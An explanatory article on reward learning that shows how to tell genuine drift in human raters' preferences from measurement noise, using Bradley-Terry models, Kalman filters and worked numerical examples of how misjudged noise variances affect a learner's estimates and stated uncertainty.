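# Telling Real Changes in Human Preferences from Noisy Feedback in Reward Learning

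## Why a changed answer can mean two different things

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function, a numerical measure of what people want, from their choices, ratings or corrections. The people who give this feedback, called raters, do not always give the same answer twice. A rater comparing two chatbot replies might prefer reply A in January, then prefer reply B when shown the same pair in June. The rater's preferences may have changed, or they may have stayed the same and the rater answered carelessly on one of the two days. The data are identical in both cases, but a system that learns from them should use them differently.

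Suppose the rater gives a number for how strongly they prefer A to B, with negative numbers favouring B. Each answer equals the true strength of the preference plus a random error with variance 1. The January answer is +1 and the June answer is −1. If the preference did not change, both answers are equally good evidence of its strength, and the best estimate is their average, 0. Averaging cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.5, so a learner that discarded the January answer would double its error variance with no benefit.

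If the preference did change, the January answer reflects a preference the rater no longer has. The average of the two answers then misses the June preference by half the size of the change, on top of the random error. For a change of size D, the average has a mean squared error of 0.5 + D²/4, while the June answer alone has an error of 1, so dropping the January answer is better once D exceeds about 1.4. If the change is 2, as the two answers suggest at face value, the average has an error of 1.5.

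In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices in every session. The 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions changed their answers to the repeated pairs around 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often for the difficult pairs. Among the half of participants whose repeated answers were steadiest, choices came to depend on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. Mental fatigue could produce that pattern, in which case the earlier, fuller judgments should count for more. It could also come from people gradually working out what they think, which would be a reason to favour the later judgments. Keswani and colleagues found that they could not tell from choices alone which had happened in an individual. They suggest reweighting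 the data where the change is legitimate, and using training methods that tolerate noise where the answers vary at random.

Even when a preference has certainly changed, the developer still has to decide whether to serve the old one or the new one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Statistics might establish that Alice's preference changed, but not which instruction the assistant should follow. Dropping a rater's earlier answer is right only if the developer has already decided to serve the rater's current preference.

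### How reward learning works

The best-known form of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to answer questions and follow instructions. People then compare responses to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that should be higher for responses people prefer. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this penalty as essential to the method.

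In that last step, the reward model replaces direct feedback from raters. If its estimate of what they want is wrong or outdated, training pushes the language model towards that estimate.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) strongly influenced the modern version of the method. In its experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip that showed better behaviour. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. With at most about five hours of this work per task, the system learned most of the tasks without access to the true score.

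Raters can also score one response at a time, for instance from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, developers usually train on comparisons and often keep ratings as supplementary data. Ratings make changes over time easier to follow because each answer is already a number, while comparisons need a formula to connect a choice with the underlying rewards.

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Write a for the reward of answer A and b for the reward of answer B. The chance that a rater prefers A is

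P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the chance of choosing A is 73 per cent. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same chance, since the formula uses only the difference between them. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50 per cent.

In the same example, a rater whose preference stays the same still picks B 27 per cent of the time. If the rater is asked twice, independently, the chance that the answers differ is 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 39 per cent. With a difference in reward of 3, that chance falls to 9 per cent. Reversals on close calls are therefore weak evidence that a rater's preference has changed, much weaker than reversals on pairs that used to be easy.

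### Drift, measurement noise and disagreement

Drift is a lasting change over time in what a person, or a fixed group of people, wants. Measurement noise is the error in a single answer around the preference held at that moment: a slip of the finger, a misread sentence, a distraction that is gone an hour later. Disagreement is a difference between people. A compact way to keep them apart is to write

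answer(i, t) = preference(i, t) + error(i, t),

where i labels the person and t the date. Drift is movement in the preference term as t advances with i held constant. Noise is the error term. Disagreement is a difference in the preference term between one i and another on the same date, so it has no bearing on why one person answered differently in January and June.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start from the version of this equation that survey researchers use. In their example, a survey asks someone twice how many hours of television they watched per day last week. The true figure is 3, but the person answers 2 one time and 4 the other. The gap must be error, because the week is over and its true figure cannot change. A preference, however, can change between two answers. The survey researchers' equation indexes the true value by person but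 not by date, which works for last week's television but cannot represent a preference that drifts.

Machine learning researchers have studied disagreement between raters far more than changes in one rater's answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes how disagreement can reflect ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation or differing values, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also treats it as an expression of human variety rather than annotation error. One common response is to fit several reward models, each for a group of like-minded people. This can help when a hundred raters split sixty to forty and each would give the same answer next year, but it does little when a single rater reverses their answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) points out that a set of reward models specified in advance has trouble accommodating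 preferences that change over time.

In pooled data, however, disagreement between raters can look like drift. Suppose 70 per cent of raters favour A in January, and 40 per cent of a different group favour A in June. The pooled preference has fallen by 30 percentage points, though nobody has changed their mind. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists a change in the audience's demographics among the causes of shifting preferences. Counting such a change as a preference shift may be good enough for a developer who wants only the current average, but not for interpreting one person's answers. Separating rater turnover from drift requires knowing who gave each answer, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that RLHF datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably include rater identities.

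Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also raise a case that doesn't fit the definitions well. They propose that weeks of stressful labelling work could steadily bias a rater's judgments in one direction. Averaging would remove the effects of stress if they were independent from one answer to the next and centred on the rater's stable preference, but not if they persisted in the same direction. A persistent error of this kind would look just like drift in the answers, even though what the person wants had stayed the same. The hypothesis comes with a plan for testing it, but the size of the effect is unknown.

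A changed answer can also have a cause other than drift or noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some raters answer without a settled preference, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Without a standing preference, a changed answer can't be a shift in that preference or an error in reporting it.

### Why standard training reads every change as noise

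A standard reward model receives a prompt and a response, but not the date and usually not the rater's identity. It therefore gives the same two rewards to a pair of responses each time the pair is judged, so the Bradley-Terry formula can explain opposite verdicts only as chance. Son and colleagues write that changes in preference over time "appear as label noise".

A rater might judge ten similar pairs in January and choose the shorter reply in eight of them, then judge ten more in June and choose the shorter reply in two. A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the January answers gives the shorter replies an advantage of 1.39, and one fitted only to the June answers gives them a disadvantage of the same size. A model fitted to all twenty answers with equal weight gives a difference of 0 and predicts a 50% chance of choosing the shorter reply, which is wrong for both months. The fit would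 be the same for a rater who was indifferent all year and chose the shorter reply in ten of the twenty pairs.

Son and colleagues add a time index to the reward, so the same reply can have one value in January and another in June, and they give older comparisons less weight in training. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds that most alignment methods assume static preferences, and Carroll and colleagues describe a single, static reward function as the existing practice.

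Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning developed around control problems in which, as Lambert explains, a given action in a given situation earns a fixed numerical return. One such reward is the energy a machine consumes, which does not depend on anyone's preferences. When researchers replaced the measured quantity with human judgment, they still assumed a fixed reward function. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model to all the comparisons collected so far and allowed for human error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. Under that assumption, even a clip with a far higher reward than the alternative has only a 95 per cent chance of being chosen. The method therefore allows for a constant level of noise but not for a rater who changes their mind.

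Assuming that preferences stay fixed is reasonable when raters spend a few hours choosing which clip shows the better robot. Most people's idea of a good backflip probably won't change in that time, though Lambert mentions that preferences can shift while a rater labels many examples in a row. The assumption becomes harder to defend when developers collect feedback over years, or when an assistant learns from one user over a long period.

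### A weekly rating

To see when the assumption fails, suppose a person rates the same thing once a week, on a scale wide enough that its ends do not matter. Each rating equals that week's preference plus an error with mean zero and variance R = 1, the measurement noise. The preference itself changes each week by a random amount with mean zero and variance Q = 0.01, the process noise. With these illustrative values, a single rating is typically off by about 1 point, while the preference typically moves by about 0.1 point in a week.

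The weekly moves are independent, so their variances add. After 22 weeks, roughly from January to June, the accumulated move has a variance of 0.22 and a typical size of just under half a point. After 100 weeks the typical move is 1 point, as large as the error in a single rating. Almost all of the change in this person's ratings from one week to the next is therefore noise, even though the preference itself can change substantially over a couple of years.

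Suppose a learner has only the January and June ratings and wants to estimate the June preference. Averaging the two gives an expected squared error of 0.5 + 0.22/4, or about 0.56, against 1 for the June rating alone. The average is more accurate even though the preference has certainly moved a little, and it stays more accurate until the ratings are 2R/Q = 200 weeks apart, nearly four years. If Q is zero, the level of the preference is deterministic, the case that *On the probability of estimating a deterministic component* (1990) examines, and the old rating stays equally useful however old it is. If Q is 0.25, a typical move of half a point a week, including the January rating makes a plain average less accurate than the later rating alone once the two are more than eight weeks apart.

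## Modelling a changing preference and working out how fast to update

With only two ratings, a learner can average them, lean towards the later one or drop the earlier one. A person who rates the same thing every week leaves a long run of answers, and the learner needs a weight for each. Econometrics offers a standard way to find these weights: a state-space model, in which a hidden quantity changes over time and observations report it with error. The simplest version, the local-level model, has two equations:

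answer(t) = preference(t) + error(t), where the error has variance R

preference(t + 1) = preference(t) + change(t), where the change has variance Q.

The errors and changes have mean zero and are independent of each other and from week to week. The second equation describes a random walk, so the preference doesn't tend to return to a usual level. *Martingale unobserved component models* (Shephard, 2013) extends the model to forecast US inflation, where the quarterly figure replaces the rating and a slowly moving underlying rate replaces the preference.

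### One update, step by step

The Kalman filter recursively computes the best current estimate of the hidden preference when Q and R are known and the noise is Gaussian. Between ratings, the learner stores m, its estimate of the preference, and P, the variance of the error in m just before the next rating arrives. It follows the same steps for each new rating y.

1. The learner forecasts the rating. Rating errors average zero, so the forecast is m. It can miss because m is wrong or because the rating is, so the forecast error has variance P + R.
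2. It computes the forecast error, v = y − m.
3. It computes the gain, K = P / (P + R), which is the part of the forecast error's variance that comes from the estimate being wrong.
4. It moves the estimate by that share of the error: new m = m + Kv.
5. It lowers the variance of the estimate to (1 − K)P, which equals KR.
6. It adds a week of drift, so the variance before the next rating is KR + Q. The estimate stays where it is, because the drift is as likely to go up as down.

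In the running example, R = 1 and Q = 0.01. After many months of ratings, the estimate is 6, its variance P is 0.105, and the person gives a rating of 8. The gain is 0.105/1.105, or 0.095, so the estimate rises by 0.19 to 6.19. The variance falls from 0.105 to 0.095, and the next week's drift raises it back to 0.105.

The filter splits the 2-point gap between the rating of 8 and its prediction among three sources, in proportion to their variances, rather than classifying the rating as a slip or a change of mind. Measurement noise (variance 1) accounts for 1.81 points, error left over from earlier weeks (variance 0.095) for 0.17, and drift since the last rating (variance 0.01) for 0.02.

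The gain depends on Q and R but not on the ratings, so a rating of 16 would also move the estimate by 9.5 per cent of the surprise. If the preference had jumped from 6 to 8 and stayed there, the estimate would take about seven ratings to cover half the distance. A jump of 2 points is twenty times the typical weekly move, so it is practically impossible under the model's assumptions.

People used rules of this form long before anyone had a theory of the gain. According to *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (Mohan, Naik and colleagues, 2015), Indian astronomers from at least AD 500 revised their planetary parameters by adding some multiple of the difference between the measured and predicted positions. They must have chosen the multiple by judgment. The Kalman filter calculates it from the two variances, but someone still has to use judgment to choose Q and R.

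### Where the gain settles

The gain is larger when the learner knows little. After the first rating, the best estimate is that rating, with an error variance of 1, and a week of drift raises this to 1.01. The gains for the second to fifth ratings are then 0.50, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.21. These are close to the gains of a plain average, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which the filter would match exactly if the preference never moved. By the twentieth rating, however, the plain average's gain is 0.05 and still falling towards zero, while the filter's is 0.099 and has nearly levelled off.

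It stops where the variance removed by each rating equals the variance added by a week of drift. To find that point, set the variance before the next rating equal to the variance before this one: P = KR + Q. Dividing by R, and writing p for P/R and q for the signal-to-noise ratio Q/R, gives

p = q + p / (1 + p).

Multiplying out leaves p² − qp − q = 0, whose positive root is

p = (q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2, with gain K = p / (1 + p).

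The table gives the result for three rates of drift, all with R = 1.

| Q per week | Typical weekly move | p | Gain K | Typical error after a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.640 | 0.390 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 0.79 |

In the last row, the preference's typical weekly change is as large as a rating's typical error. Even then, the learner should move its estimate only 62 per cent of the way towards the latest rating.

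The gain also takes longer to settle when q is smaller. It is within 0.01 of its final value by the fifth rating with q = 0.25, and by the sixteenth with q = 0.01. A system that collects only a dozen answers from each person about slowly changing preferences never reaches the steady state, and should use the step-by-step gains.

### What the ratio sets, and what it leaves open

The gain K depends on Q and R only through their ratio, q. A person with R = 4 and Q = 0.04 has noisier ratings and faster drift than the person in the running example, but q is still 0.01 and the gain is still 0.095. Given the same ratings, a learner would produce the same estimates for both.

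The estimate for the second person is less certain. The error variance after a rating is KR, which is 0.095 for the first person and 0.38 for the second, so the 95 per cent intervals are about ±0.6 and ±1.2 points respectively. This matters if the system acts only when its estimate of what someone wants is certain enough, or if it asks questions where its estimates are least certain.

Shephard makes the same point by rescaling the data. Doubling every rating, say by replacing a 5-point scale with a 10-point one, multiplies both variances by four and leaves q unchanged. He therefore prefers to describe the model by q and one overall noise level. Someone who guesses Q and R separately can easily change their ratio by accident when the scale changes.

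### A constant gain is exponential weighting

Once the gain is constant, the update is new m = (1 − K) × old m + K × y. Each earlier estimate came from the same formula, so substituting them in turn gives the latest rating a weight of K, the one before it K(1 − K), the one before that K(1 − K)², and so on. The filter is then an exponentially weighted average of the ratings, with discount factor 1 − K. Shephard credits this result to Muth (1960).

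In the running example, the discount factor is 0.905, so a June rating has a weight of 9.5 per cent and a January rating, 22 weeks older, has about 1 per cent. When those were the only two ratings, they should have had nearly equal weight. The January rating now counts for much less because the learner also has 21 ratings from the weeks between.

The length of such a learner's memory can be expressed in several ways. Shephard uses the time until a rating's weight falls to a tenth of its starting value, which is 23 weeks for q = 0.01, 4.7 for q = 0.25 and 2.4 for q = 1. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) uses the time constant, which is the time until the weight falls to 37 per cent of its starting value. It equals −1/ln(1 − K) when time is counted in observations. For the local-level model, the time constant is very close to √(R/Q), which gives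 10 weeks in the running example, 2 weeks for q = 0.25 and 1 week for q = 1.

The best memory is about 10 weeks, the square root of the 100 weeks it takes the preference to drift as far as the typical error in a single rating. At 10 weeks, noise and drift contribute equally to the error. An average of ten ratings has a noise variance of 1/10, and over ten weeks the preference accumulates a drift variance of 10 × 0.01, which is also 1/10. Drift would dominate the error with a much longer memory, and noise would dominate with a much shorter one.

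The relation also runs backwards. In the steady state p = K/(1 − K), and q = p − K, so

q = K² / (1 − K).

Multiplying the weight of old feedback by 0.9 each week gives a gain of 0.1 and implies q = 0.011, which means a weekly drift about a tenth the size of the rating error. A factor of 0.99 implies a drift of about a hundredth of the rating error, and a factor of 0.5 implies seven tenths of it. A developer who picks a discount factor for convenience is still assuming a rate of drift, and can check whether that rate is plausible for the people concerned.

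The filter matches exponential weighting exactly only in the steady state, which it reaches later when q is small. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (Donker van Heel and Shephard, 2025) uses a version of the weighted average that divides by the sum of the weights so far, which removes most of the early difference. With a discount factor of 0.905, this average has a gain of 0.52 at the second rating and 0.24 at the fifth, compared with 0.50 and 0.21 for the filter.

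They also define a smoother, which estimates a past value from the data before and after it, with weights that fall off exponentially in each direction. In the running example, this cuts the error variance from 0.095 to 0.050 for a week in the middle of a long record. An estimate made in December of what the person wanted in June should therefore use the autumn ratings too.

### Missed weeks and uneven drift

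Real feedback rarely arrives every week. Systems that rate sports players usually handle gaps by letting the drift variance grow in proportion to the time since the last observation, as Szczecinski and Tihon (2021) describe in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*. If the person in the running example gives no rating for ten weeks, the variance of the estimate grows from 0.095 to 0.195, and the next rating has a gain of 0.16 instead of 0.095. The gain then gradually returns to its usual level. A learner with a fixed gain would give the first rating after the ten-week gap the same weight as any other.

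The rate of drift may also change. A person might hold steady views for a year, then revise them within a month of starting a new job. Shephard lets both variances change over time and tracks them with a thousand or more Kalman filters running in parallel, keeping those that fit the data best. The discount factor then adjusts as the evidence changes. This method needs a long record, because the learner has to infer the preference, the noise and the speed of drift from a single series of answers.

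### Several preference weights

A person's rating of a chatbot reply usually depends on several qualities. Suppose it equals a weight on accuracy times the reply's accuracy, plus a weight on brevity times its brevity, plus an error. The hidden state is now the pair of weights. P becomes a table of variances and covariances, and Q becomes one too, so that a taste for brevity can drift faster than a taste for accuracy. If h is the list of the reply's qualities, the gain is a list with one entry for each weight:

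K = Ph / (hᵀPh + R).

The term hᵀPh is the part of the forecast's variance that comes from uncertainty about the weights. Suppose both weights have a variance of 1, with no covariance, and R = 1. A reply scores 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, and its rating is 2 points above the forecast. The gains are 0.44 and 0.22, so the weight on accuracy rises by 0.89 and the weight on brevity by 0.44.

The update also gives the two weights a covariance of −0.22, because the rating was much more informative about their combined effect than about each one separately. If a later reply shows that the person cares less about accuracy than the learner estimated, the filter raises the weight on brevity, even without new evidence about brevity. A learner that ignored the covariance could mistake this adjustment for drift.

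The full table becomes impractical with very many weights. Szczecinski and Tihon describe how the rating systems Glicko (for chess) and TrueSkill (for online games) drop the covariances and keep only a variance for each player. A version that needs even less computation uses a single variance for all players, which is reasonable when they have played a similar number of games.

### Learning from choices instead of ratings

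These rating systems apply here because a game between two players has the same form as a comparison between two responses. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) treats Glicko as a form of Kalman filter for the Bradley-Terry model. Setting the drift rate to zero gives the static Bradley-Terry model.

The ordinary filter needs the forecast to be a straight-line function of the hidden state, and the chance of choosing A is an S-shaped function of the difference in reward. The extended Kalman filter replaces the curve with its tangent at the current estimate. Write m for the estimated reward of A minus that of B, and c = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) for the predicted chance of choosing A. The slope of the curve at that point is c(1 − c). Record the choice as y = 1 for A and y = 0 for B, and let V be the variance of the choice around its predicted chance.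 The update is then

new m = m + K(y − c), with K = P × slope / (slope² × P + V).

A yes-or-no outcome with chance c has variance c(1 − c), so this is the natural value for V. One choice then carries as much information about the difference in reward as a numerical rating with error variance 1/(c(1 − c)). This error variance is 4 when the learner expects either option to be chosen equally often, 5.1 when it expects A 73 per cent of the time, and 21 when it expects A 95 per cent of the time. If the difference drifts with Q = 0.01 a week and the person makes one close comparison a week, the time constant doubles from 10 weeks to 20. Comparisons are quick to collect, but a learner that relies on them has to average over a longer period and so follows drift more slowly.

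A simpler method is available when a person judges the same pair repeatedly. Donker van Heel and Shephard convert the discounted share of occasions on which the person chose option A into a difference in reward. A share of 73 per cent gives a difference of 1. A person who has always chosen A would get an infinite difference, but the method can keep the estimate finite by pulling it towards a long-run average.

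### Why choices do not fix a noise scale

A numerical rating comes in units, and its error can be measured in the same units. A choice has none. To see what this does, add an explicit noise scale s to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/s)).

The chance of choosing A is 73 per cent when the rewards are 2 and 1 and s = 1, and also when the rewards are 4 and 2 and s = 2. Doubling all the rewards and the noise s leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no number of choices is enough to estimate s. The usual convention is to set s = 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

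Q has to follow the same convention. A drift variance of 0.01 with s = 1 describes the same behaviour as 0.04 with s = 2. We can estimate from choices how fast a preference drifts relative to the noise, which is what the gain requires, but not the size of the drift or the noise separately.

The convention of fixing s at 1 does more harm when the noise changes. Suppose a rater starts to take more care, so that s falls from 1 to 0.5 while the rewards stay at 2 and 1. The chance of choosing A rises from 73 to 88 per cent. The model can fit this only by doubling the difference in reward, so it shows a stronger preference although the rater has only become more consistent. If every difference appears to double at once, greater care is the more likely explanation, but drawing that conclusion requires knowledge of raters as well as their choices.

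### Brand choice and recommender systems

Marketing researchers fitted models of this kind to people's choices well before reward-learning researchers did. Lachaab, Ansari and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling preference evolution in discrete choice models*, followed household purchases in one category of packaged goods over eight years. They modelled each household's choice as depending on its liking for each brand and its response to variables such as price, and fixed the scale by setting one of the error variances to one. They found that preferences varied significantly over that period, and that models that held preferences constant gave misleading accounts of buyers' sensitivity to price and promotions.

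Lachaab and colleagues model drift in the population's average tastes. Each household's tastes differ from that average by a constant amount, so all households' tastes change by the same amount each period. They acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic, and made it partly because many households bought nothing in a given period. Their result is evidence that average tastes in a market drift, but it doesn't show how much any one buyer's tastes do. They also discuss the main drawback of a random walk, that its variance grows without limit. An alternative is to pull the preference back towards a usual level each period.

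*Correlated Dynamics in Marketing Sensitivities* (2021) replaces the random walk with a Gaussian process, which makes preferences similar on nearby dates and produces smoother paths. It also includes a comparison model that, like the 2006 study's model, lets the population average change over time but keeps individual differences fixed.

Recommender systems model individuals more directly. *Dynamic Matrix Factorization* (Sun, Varshney and Subbian, 2011) gave each user a short list of hidden tastes and tracked each list with a separate Kalman filter, while item characteristics stayed fixed. A user's tastes could follow a trajectory as well as wander. For example, a parent might want products for toddlers at first and for adolescents later. The method learned the process and measurement noise from the data, and its estimates settled after about 10 to 20 rounds of re-estimation.

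The test used 500 simulated users, 500 items and 20 time steps, with a process-noise variance of 0.05 and a measurement-noise variance of 0.1. The filter tracked the simulated tastes well from only 0.5 per cent of the possible ratings, while two established methods did poorly. But the researchers had generated the data from a state-space model, partly because it was unclear whether datasets such as Netflix's would fit one. The experiment therefore shows that the filter can recover drift of the assumed kind, but not whether real viewers' tastes drift that way.

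*Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) describes a later recommender by Gultekin and Paisley in which the rate of drift also changes over time, much as in Shephard's inflation model.

### Reward learners built on the filter

Losey and O'Malley (2018) presented an early reward learner of this type in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*. In one example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee and its user pushes it away from a laptop. The robot uses such corrections to infer how much the user minds the cup passing over the laptop or the table. Earlier methods compared the corrected path with the original and moved the preference weights by a fixed learning rate times the difference. Losey and O'Malley replaced the learning rate with a Kalman gain, so that a correction has more effect on weights the robot is uncertain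 about.

Process noise represented users unintentionally shifting their preferences between corrections because they do not know exactly what they want. Measurement noise represented the difficulty of guiding an arm with many joints along the intended path. The paper gives no values for either.

In simulations, the filter learned the weights faster than the older method, even though the simulated users gave biased corrections that violated the filter's assumptions. But the true weights never changed during a run, so the advantage came from tracking uncertainty, and the experiment did not test how well the robot would follow a user who changed their mind.

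*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) applies an extended Kalman filter to a neural-network reward model that learns from comparisons. The filter's hidden state is a set of 200 numbers that control the network's much larger set of parameters. After a warm-up on 8 comparisons, the filter processes 60 more, one at a time, without revisiting earlier ones. On simulated control tasks, it predicted held-out comparisons as well as or better than four other methods that track uncertainty. It also ran about five times as fast as a common alternative that trains several networks.

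They set the process-noise variance to 0.0001, and both the measurement-noise variance and the initial variance of each parameter to 0.07. The measurement noise allows for mistaken labels, which they estimate make up about 5 to 10 per cent of the comparisons. A value of 0.07 is reasonable because it is the variance of a yes-or-no label that is wrong about 8 per cent of the time. The process noise slightly perturbs the parameters at every step to stop the network from overfitting the answers it has already processed.

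Zhou and Biyik tried other values, each roughly three times the last, and found the results sensitive to all three settings. With a large initial variance and small measurement noise, the updates were very large, and accuracy on new comparisons improved for a few questions and then declined steadily. With a small initial variance and large measurement noise, the model barely learned. Process noise much above 0.0001 prevented learning, and tiny values made the calculation numerically unstable. Such searches are common in the wider field, and Mohan and colleagues complain that most users of Kalman filters have "tweaked rather than tuned" them.

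A fixed measurement noise also changes which answers count most. Suppose the learner's estimate of a single difference in reward has a variance of 1, and it expects A with 99 per cent confidence. If the person picks B, the filter lowers its estimate by 0.14 with V fixed at 0.07, and by 0.98 with V set to c(1 − c). With the fixed value, the filter treats a reversal on an easy pair mainly as a labelling mistake, which suits data with randomly flipped labels. But these reversals are also the best evidence that a preference has changed, and the filter would respond to them slowly.

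The main experiments could not reveal that weakness, because a fixed reward function generated the labels. Over 60 comparisons, the process noise adds 0.006 to the variance of each number, less than a tenth of the initial 0.07, so the filter discounts older comparisons very little. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the method could suit changing data, but a developer would have to choose a new process noise value for a person whose preferences drift, since 0.0001 is the value that kept this network learning, not an estimate of how fast anyone's preferences change.

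## What goes wrong when either kind of noise is misjudged

Developers rarely know the true values of Q and R, so the Kalman filter usually runs on guesses. Wrong guesses can produce the wrong gain, which makes the estimates less accurate. They can also make the filter's calculated error variance a poor guide to the estimates' accuracy. *Performance Analysis of Distributed Filtering under Mismatched Noise Covariances* (Lyu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between the error variance a filter would have with the right values, the one it calculates, and the one it actually has. The paper analyzes networks of sensors, and a learner with a single rater is the simplest case.

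### The error for any fixed gain

Suppose a learner uses a fixed gain K, right or wrong, and let S be the actual variance of its error after a rating. A week of drift adds Q. The learner then moves a share K of the way towards the next rating, so it keeps a share 1 − K of its old error and takes on a share K of the rating's error. The two are independent, so once the error variance has settled,

S = (1 − K)²(S + Q) + K²R.

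Collecting the terms in S gives

S = [(1 − K)²Q + K²R] / [K(2 − K)].

The part with Q comes from lagging behind the preference, and the part with R comes from following errors in the ratings. The table splits the total into these two parts for the running example, with Q = 0.01 and R = 1.

| Gain K | Error from lag | Error from ratings | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
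| 0.095 (best) | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 0.39 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Lyu and colleagues prove that, with a single source of measurements, wrong values of Q and R never give a smaller actual error than the right ones. But a roughly fourfold mistake in Q/R, which doubles or halves the gain relative to its best value, raises the error variance by only about 30 per cent. A developer who knows the ratio only to within a factor of four can therefore still build a reasonable learner.

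### Why chasing noise and missing drift cost different amounts

A learner that reacts too strongly can at worst copy the latest rating, which gives an error variance of R = 1. Reacting too weakly has no such limit, because at small gains the lag adds about Q/(2K) to the error variance, an amount that doubles each time the gain K halves. A gain of 0.005 is as bad as copying the latest rating, and a gain of 0.001 eventually gives an error variance of 5.

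Missing drift isn't always worse. The table compares a gain about four times the best one (0.39) with a gain about a tenth of it (0.01). If both were wrong by a factor of ten, the error variance would be 0.90 for the gain that was too high and 0.52 for the one that was too low. The lack of an upper limit on error when the gain is too low matters only for learners that barely update.

Error also builds up faster when the gain is too high than when it is too low. Suppose a learner starts with the best filter's error variance of 0.095. If its gain rises to 0.39, the error variance reaches 0.24 within three weeks and then stays near there. If its gain falls to 0.01, the error variance takes 22 weeks to reach 0.24 and is still only 0.36 after a year. In a six-month trial, the two learners would therefore look about equally inaccurate, although the low-gain learner would still be getting worse.

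Users would also notice different kinds of mistakes from the two learners. With a gain of 0.39, half of any error disappears in about a week and a half, but new rating errors replace it, so the mistakes keep changing. With a gain of 0.01, half of any error remains after 69 weeks, so users would see the same mistake for more than a year.

### Four ways to misjudge the noise

Two misjudgements can produce the same wrong gain but very different uncertainty estimates. In each row below, only one of the two assumed values is wrong.

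| Misjudgement | Assumed Q | Assumed R | Gain | Stated error variance | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q too high | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| R too low | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| Q too low | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| R too high | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

When Q is too high, the learner attributes too much of the gap between a rating and its forecast to drift. A rating 2 points below the forecast lowers its estimate by 0.78, whereas the best filter would lower it by 0.19. The estimate typically moves by 0.44 points a week, although the preference moves by only 0.1. The assistant changes its behaviour after one irritable rating and changes back soon afterwards. The learner also overstates its uncertainty, so an assistant that asks questions when unsure would ask too many.

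If **R is too low**, the estimates are as jumpy as before, but the learner treats each rating as almost exact. Its 95 per cent interval is about ±0.24 points and contains the true preference only 38 per cent of the time. An assistant that acts without asking whenever its interval is narrow would act on ratings that were low only because the rater was in a bad mood.

If Q is set too low, the assistant seems not to respond when users change their minds. After a lasting change of 2 points, the estimate needs 69 ratings to cover half the distance, compared with about seven for the best filter. The calculated error variance is a fiftieth of the actual one, and the 95 per cent interval contains the user's preference only 22 per cent of the time. If Q = 0, the filter is a plain average. After a year of weekly ratings, its calculated error variance is 0.02, but the actual figure is 0.19. As more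 ratings come in, the calculated variance keeps falling while the actual one keeps rising.

**If R is too high**, the assistant is equally slow to respond, but it overstates its uncertainty, giving an interval of about ±2 points when ±1.4 would do. It might repeatedly ask what the person wants and then barely use the answers.

Lyu and colleagues prove, for each variance separately, that assuming too high a value makes the stated uncertainty too large and assuming too low a value makes it too small. Engineers call the first case pessimistic tuning and the second optimistic tuning, as *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) explains. Optimistic tuning is usually more dangerous for a reward learner, because the small stated uncertainty does not prompt the system to ask for help when its estimate is wrong.

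### When two mistakes cancel

Since the gain depends only on Q/R, a learner with both values wrong by the same factor makes the same estimates as one with the correct values, but its error bars are wrong. If both values are four times too high, the stated 95 per cent interval in the running example is twice as wide as it should be. If both are four times too low, the interval is half as wide as it should be, about ±0.3, and contains the preference only 67 per cent of the time. Users who only receive recommendations would not notice the mistake, and comparing the accuracy of different learners' predictions would not reveal it.

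Mistakes in opposite directions can instead give correct error bars around unnecessarily poor estimates. Suppose the learner assumes Q = 0.032 and R = 0.64. The high Q makes its calculated uncertainty too large and the low R makes it too small. These effects cancel, so the calculated error variance of 0.13 is correct. But both mistakes raise the gain, to 0.2, which makes the estimates worse. With the correct Q and R, the error variance would have been 0.095.

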